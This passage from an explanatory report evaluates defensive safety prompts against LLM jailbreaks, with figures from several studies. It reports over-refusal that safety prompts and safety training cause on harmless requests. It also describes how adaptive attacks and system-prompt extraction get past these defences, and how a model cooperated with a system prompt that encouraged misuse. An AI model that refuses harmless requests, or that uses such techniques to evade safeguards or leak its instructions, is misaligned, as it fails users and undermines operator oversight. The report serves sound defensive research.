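A prompt can also supply some refusals that a model lacks. On OpenChat, PAT reduced the success rate of plain harmful requests from 63% to 26%, RPO reduced it to 35%, and DRO to 24%. But none of the three made the refusals hold up against jailbreaks. With PAT, for example, PAIR still succeeded 95% of the time. DDPO stopped nearly all attacks on the same frozen model, but its small network has millions of trained weights and so can add much more than a short string can.

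### Why safety prompts cause over-refusal

A defence can make a model refuse more of everything, or it can help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, call the first effect a safety shift and the second harmfulness discrimination. They asked LLaVA-1.5-13B whether it would comply with or refuse each request, and recorded the probability it gave to refusing. For each group of requests, they then calculated

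mean shift = average refusal probability with the defence − average without it.

Suppose a reminder raises the average from 0.40 to 0.60 for harmful requests and from 0.10 to 0.30 for harmless ones. Both averages rise by 0.20, so the gap between the groups stays at 0.30 and the model is no better at telling them apart. Written reminders mostly had this effect. Rewriting the request, for instance by adding a description of the picture or of the user's intention, tended to widen the gap.

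The benefit of rewriting was much smaller in the model's actual answers. On MOSSBench, a set of image-and-text requests in which many harmless ones look harmful, the undefended model refused 30% of harmful requests and answered 96% of harmless ones. A reminder to be responsible raised refusals of harmful requests to 47% but lowered answers to harmless ones to 92%. With a description of the user's intention, the model refused 26% of harmful requests and answered 97% of harmless ones, so this defence preserved helpfulness but provided no protection. Long and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of defence for a better balance.

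Long and colleagues did not test RPO, but a search that rewards only refusals selects only for a safety shift. This agrees with Zheng and colleagues' finding that written safety prompts push harmful and harmless requests in similar directions inside the model.

Newer models show the same trade-off. Fu and colleagues wrote a safety instruction for requests scattered through long texts, and it made all three models they tested much safer. They also asked the models 100 harmless but sensitive questions at each of three text lengths, and counted only complete refusals.

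| Model | Over-refusal without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 4.7% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.3% | 13.3% |

GPT-5.2's refusals rose from about 7 in 300 answers to 40. GPT-4.1's fall of five answers may be chance. A stricter count that included partial or evasive answers might well show larger losses. GPT-5.2 still answered most of the sensitive questions, which is far better than RPO's result on Vicuna.

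Further safety training can also increase over-refusal. Fu and colleagues found that a small reasoning model's over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 1.6% to 36.4% after training with the STAR-1 examples, and to 41.2% with SafePATH. An operator can at least remove a prompt that causes too many refusals, whereas undoing retraining means going back to the earlier model.

### Tokens and delay

The strongest point in favour of optimised strings is their low running cost. PAT adds 15 tokens to each request and RPO adds 20, while the handwritten instruction in Mo and colleagues' tests has 53 words, or perhaps 60 tokens. For an operator with a million requests a day, at a price of $1 per million input tokens, RPO would cost $20 a day and the instruction about $60. Both amounts are small compared with the cost of generating a million answers.

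The position of the text also affects how much computation it needs. If the same text begins every request, software can process it once and reuse the result, but text that follows the user's message has to be processed each time. A handwritten instruction in the system prompt may therefore need less computation in practice than a shorter suffix.

Defences that call a model more than once, such as Intention Analysis, are much slower. SmoothLLM makes randomly altered copies of the input, ten in Mo and colleagues' tests, and combines the results. It also reduced Vicuna 7B's MMLU score from 51.2% to 39.3%. Obidov and colleagues describe DDPO's added work as minimal but don't time it.

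Extra reasoning uses a lot of compute because the model has to write it out. When Fu and colleagues raised GPT-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to high, the average length of its reasoning grew from 311 to 3,884 characters, an increase of roughly 900 tokens. Their safety instruction adds only a short text to the input.

An operator only has to run the search once for a given model. Zhou and colleagues estimate that finding RPO's suffix takes about an eighth of the computation needed to find a GCG attack string. An operator who switches to a new model would have to test the suffix again and might have to repeat the search.

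Retries after over-refusal can use more of the operator's computation than the defence itself. In the Vicuna example, RPO adds 220,000 tokens across the 11,000 requests. If each of the 7,911 additional people it fails to help retries once, at 500 tokens per attempt, the retries use almost four million tokens, 18 times as many as RPO adds.

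## What happens when the attacker adapts to the defence?

Defensive prompts stop far fewer attacks when the attacker can study the defence and try again. GCG's success rate against Vicuna 7B protected by PAT was 1% when the attacker didn't know about the defensive prefix, but 23% when they did. RPO did well in its creators' test against adaptive attacks, but other researchers later got past it at least 96% of the time.

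### Why old attacks are a weak test

Many tests of defences replay known jailbreaks or run a standard attack program without adapting it to the defence. These tests measure how well the defence stops those particular attacks, but a real attacker who gets a refusal can change the prompt.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that such tests give a false sense of security. Public collections of jailbreaks are small, so a defence can easily fit them too closely, and new attacks will differ from the old ones. A system that handles only familiar cases is still of some use in most applications of machine learning, but in security, attackers look for the unfamiliar cases. Nasr and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker knows how the system works, a principle from nineteenth-century cryptography.

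Repetition alone also helps the attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, after 100 attempts and about 95% after 300. Real attempts aren't independent, and some requests may never work, but an attacker who learns from each reply can do better than one who only repeats attempts. In Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), Grok repeatedly refused when reporters tried a jailbreak found by the security firm Mindgard, but Mindgard said that repeated attempts could eventually succeed.

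### What the creators of PAT and RPO found

Mo and colleagues repeated four of their attacks, assuming that the attacker knew both the model's weights and the defence. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Model | Attack | No defence | PAT, attacker unaware | PAT, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | GCG | 92% | 1% | 23% |
| | AutoDAN | 72% | 5% | 37% |
| | PAIR | 79% | 1% | 21% |
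| | TAP | 55% | 2% | 18% |
| Llama 2 7B | GCG | 36% | 0% | 12% |
| | AutoDAN | 20% | 2% | 9% |
| | PAIR | 60% | 1% | 15% |
| | TAP | 47% | 1% | 13% |

PAT still reduced the average success rate to about a third of its undefended level on both models, which Mo and colleagues describe as reliable robustness. But an attacker can try all four methods on the same request, so the overall risk on Vicuna is at least 37%. Mo and colleagues also don't explain what changed for PAIR and TAP. Both attacks normally revise their prompts using the target's replies, so they should have adapted to the prefix in the first test too.

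RPO's results look much better. When Zhou and colleagues let attackers optimise against the suffix on Vicuna 13B, PAIR's success rate rose only from 16% to 20% and GCG's from 0% to 1%. On Llama 2, both rates stayed at 0%.

However, this test left out the handwritten jailbreaks from a public website, which had already succeeded 70% of the time against RPO on Vicuna. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who can switch between jailbreaks until one works. That attacker would use the handwritten ones, so the success rate on Vicuna would be at least 70%, not 20%.

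### Stronger attackers against twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. They used automated attackers with large computing budgets and a contest with more than 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so a judge's mistakes can't explain the result. They presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

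Three of the 12 defences were prompts, and RPO was the only one designed mainly for jailbreaks. On HarmBench, two automated attacks succeeded against it 98% and 96% of the time. The second was a version of GCG, which had succeeded only 1% of the time in Zhou and colleagues' adaptive test. The two tests used different requests, and Nasr and colleagues don't report how often their attacks worked without RPO, so it's unclear how much the suffix reduced their success rates.

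RPO failed even though its search includes a simulated attacker. Nasr and colleagues write that adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when it optimises attacks during training. RPO does something similar when optimising a prompt, so its simulated attacker may have been too weak, or 20 tokens may be too few to resist a strong one.

The other two prompts are handwritten defences against prompt injection. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside text. The table compares a fixed attack with an adaptive one. The last column gives the median number of tries the adaptive attack needed when it succeeded.

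| Model | Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 25% | 100% | 17 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
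| | Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 38 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so a test using only this attack would have given the model a perfect score even without a defence. On Gemini and Llama, the prompts barely delayed the adaptive attacker.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompts offer no improvement over an undefended model. This conclusion is too strong for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting reduced the success rate by 28 points. The test had 80 cases, so the reduction is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers expect that a larger budget would also have broken GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

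Other kinds of defence did little better. Attacks succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model to resist jailbreaks. Three of four filters let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. An operator therefore has little reason to think that replacing a defensive prompt with one of these methods would solve the problem.

### Can the defence stay secret?

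Mo and colleagues argue that defenders should aim for protection against an attacker who can't see key parts of the defence. This reasonably describes many users of commercial chatbots, who have only black-box access. If the prefix stays secret, the relevant attack success rates are those for an attacker unaware of the defence.

But models often reveal their prompts. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a random 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models and told the models never to reveal it. An AI agent guided by a researcher obtained the exact code from 296 of them, or 82%. A model was counted if it revealed the code once. PAT's situation is fairly similar, because an attacker who wants to optimise against the prefix must obtain a short, meaningless string exactly. Serpa and colleagues point out that leaking the code doesn't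 show that a model would also give harmful answers.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026; not the group that developed DRO) report in *Just Ask* that they recovered the system prompts of all 41 commercial models they tried, with at most 20 attempts each. Telling a model not to reveal its prompt reduced the quality of the recovered text by only 6%, and describing the likely attacks reduced it by 18.4%.

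The result for all 41 models is less certain than it sounds, because a model's answers only had to agree with one another, not with the real prompt. A model that consistently made up typical instructions would also have counted. The evidence is better for one part of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where Zheng and colleagues could compare the recovered text with the original and found that the meaning closely matched.

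An operator can try to detect attempts to extract the prompt. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) notes that weak signs of an attempt can add up over a conversation, but that a direct attempt may succeed with a single message.

Nobody seems to have carefully measured how long a product's prompt stays secret, but the known cases suggest that operators shouldn't count on much time. VentureBeat reported that users had found a hidden instruction in Grok 3 while it was still xAI's newest model. Serpa and colleagues mention public collections of system prompts from more than 30 AI products. Some companies don't try to keep their prompts secret, and xAI publishes the ones for its consumer products. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use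 it as a security control.

An operator could replace the prefix regularly, which would help against attacks that depend on the exact string. But many attackers don't need to know the string. The participants in Nasr and colleagues' contest didn't know whether a defence was in place, but seeing the system's responses was enough for at least one of them to succeed in every scenario. So even if the prefix stayed perfectly secret, it would not be safe to rely on tests in which the attacker can't learn from the replies.

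### A prompt as one layer among several

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that RPO doesn't usually give full protection, and suggest combining it with other defences. If a prompt lets through 10% of attacks and a filter independently misses 10% of those, only 1% succeed. But if the filter misses the same attacks as the prompt, 10% still succeed, and an adaptive attacker looks for those attacks. Nasr and colleagues' attacks got past several filters used together.

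xAI used a handwritten prompt as one of several layers. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a system prompt with a refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks, in addition to safety training and filters for some harmful requests. With these safeguards, Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests, including those with jailbreaks. xAI states that the policy and the warning made a large difference, but doesn't give the rates without them. Nasr and colleagues cite this model card as an example of testing with a fixed set of known attacks, so the 1% says little about adaptive attackers.

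The security firm SplxAI tested Grok 4 without a system prompt, and the model scored 0.42% on a safety test, compared with 18.04% for GPT-4o. SplxAI sells tools for strengthening prompts, so it benefits from this finding. If the result is right, Grok 4 depended heavily on its system prompt for protection, and its underlying defences were weak.

xAI later moved the policy into training. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from December, describes its most basic safeguard as both training and instructing models to decline clearly criminal requests that risk severe harm. By April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes training the model to reason about the refusal policy, along with input filters, and doesn't mention a safety prompt. Jailbreaks in the user's message succeeded 1% to 2% of the time. However, the model carried out 30% of harmful tasks in a test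 of AI agents, compared with 14% for Grok 4. The models differ in many ways, so the change of method may not be the cause.

The Grok 4.20 card also reports that the model cooperated in 32% of tests where the system prompt encouraged misuse, up from 16% for Grok 4. xAI attributes this to better instruction-following. A model that follows a defensive prompt more reliably may also follow a harmful one more reliably, which matters when a provider lets customers write the system prompt.

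Even so, a weak defence can be worth adding if it has few drawbacks. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attackers, and the same is probably true of prompts. Prompts can also interfere less than filters with ordinary work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary tasks without a defence, 73% to 75% with either of the two prompts, and 39% to 72% with the four filters. But one of the prompts, Spotlighting, reduced Llama 3.3's completion rate from 57% to 39%.

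### Changing the prompt as attacks appear

A prompt is much easier to change than a model's weights, so an operator could respond to a jailbreak by changing the system prompt. The software developer Simon Willison quotes xAI's account of doing this for two problems with Grok 4, neither of them a jailbreak, and publishing the new prompt. In one case, when users asked for its surname, the model searched the internet and picked up an offensive name from a viral joke.

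Lakera, a company that sells AI security products, argues that defences need to adapt because static ones create a false sense of security. It also warns that defences in the system prompt can make answers shorter and worse. An operator would therefore need to test each new version of the defence on harmless requests as well as attacks, which takes time.

Updates work best against jailbreaks that many people copy, because one change can stop every copy. They help less against someone who develops new ones. The operator has to notice an attack before responding, and by then the model has already given the harmful answer. An update based on that attack may also fail to stop the next one, just as a defence can pass a fixed test and still fail in use. The attacker can also work faster than the operator. A new RPO search takes a few hours, while the adaptive attack on Gemini typically needed 14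 tries to get past either prompt.
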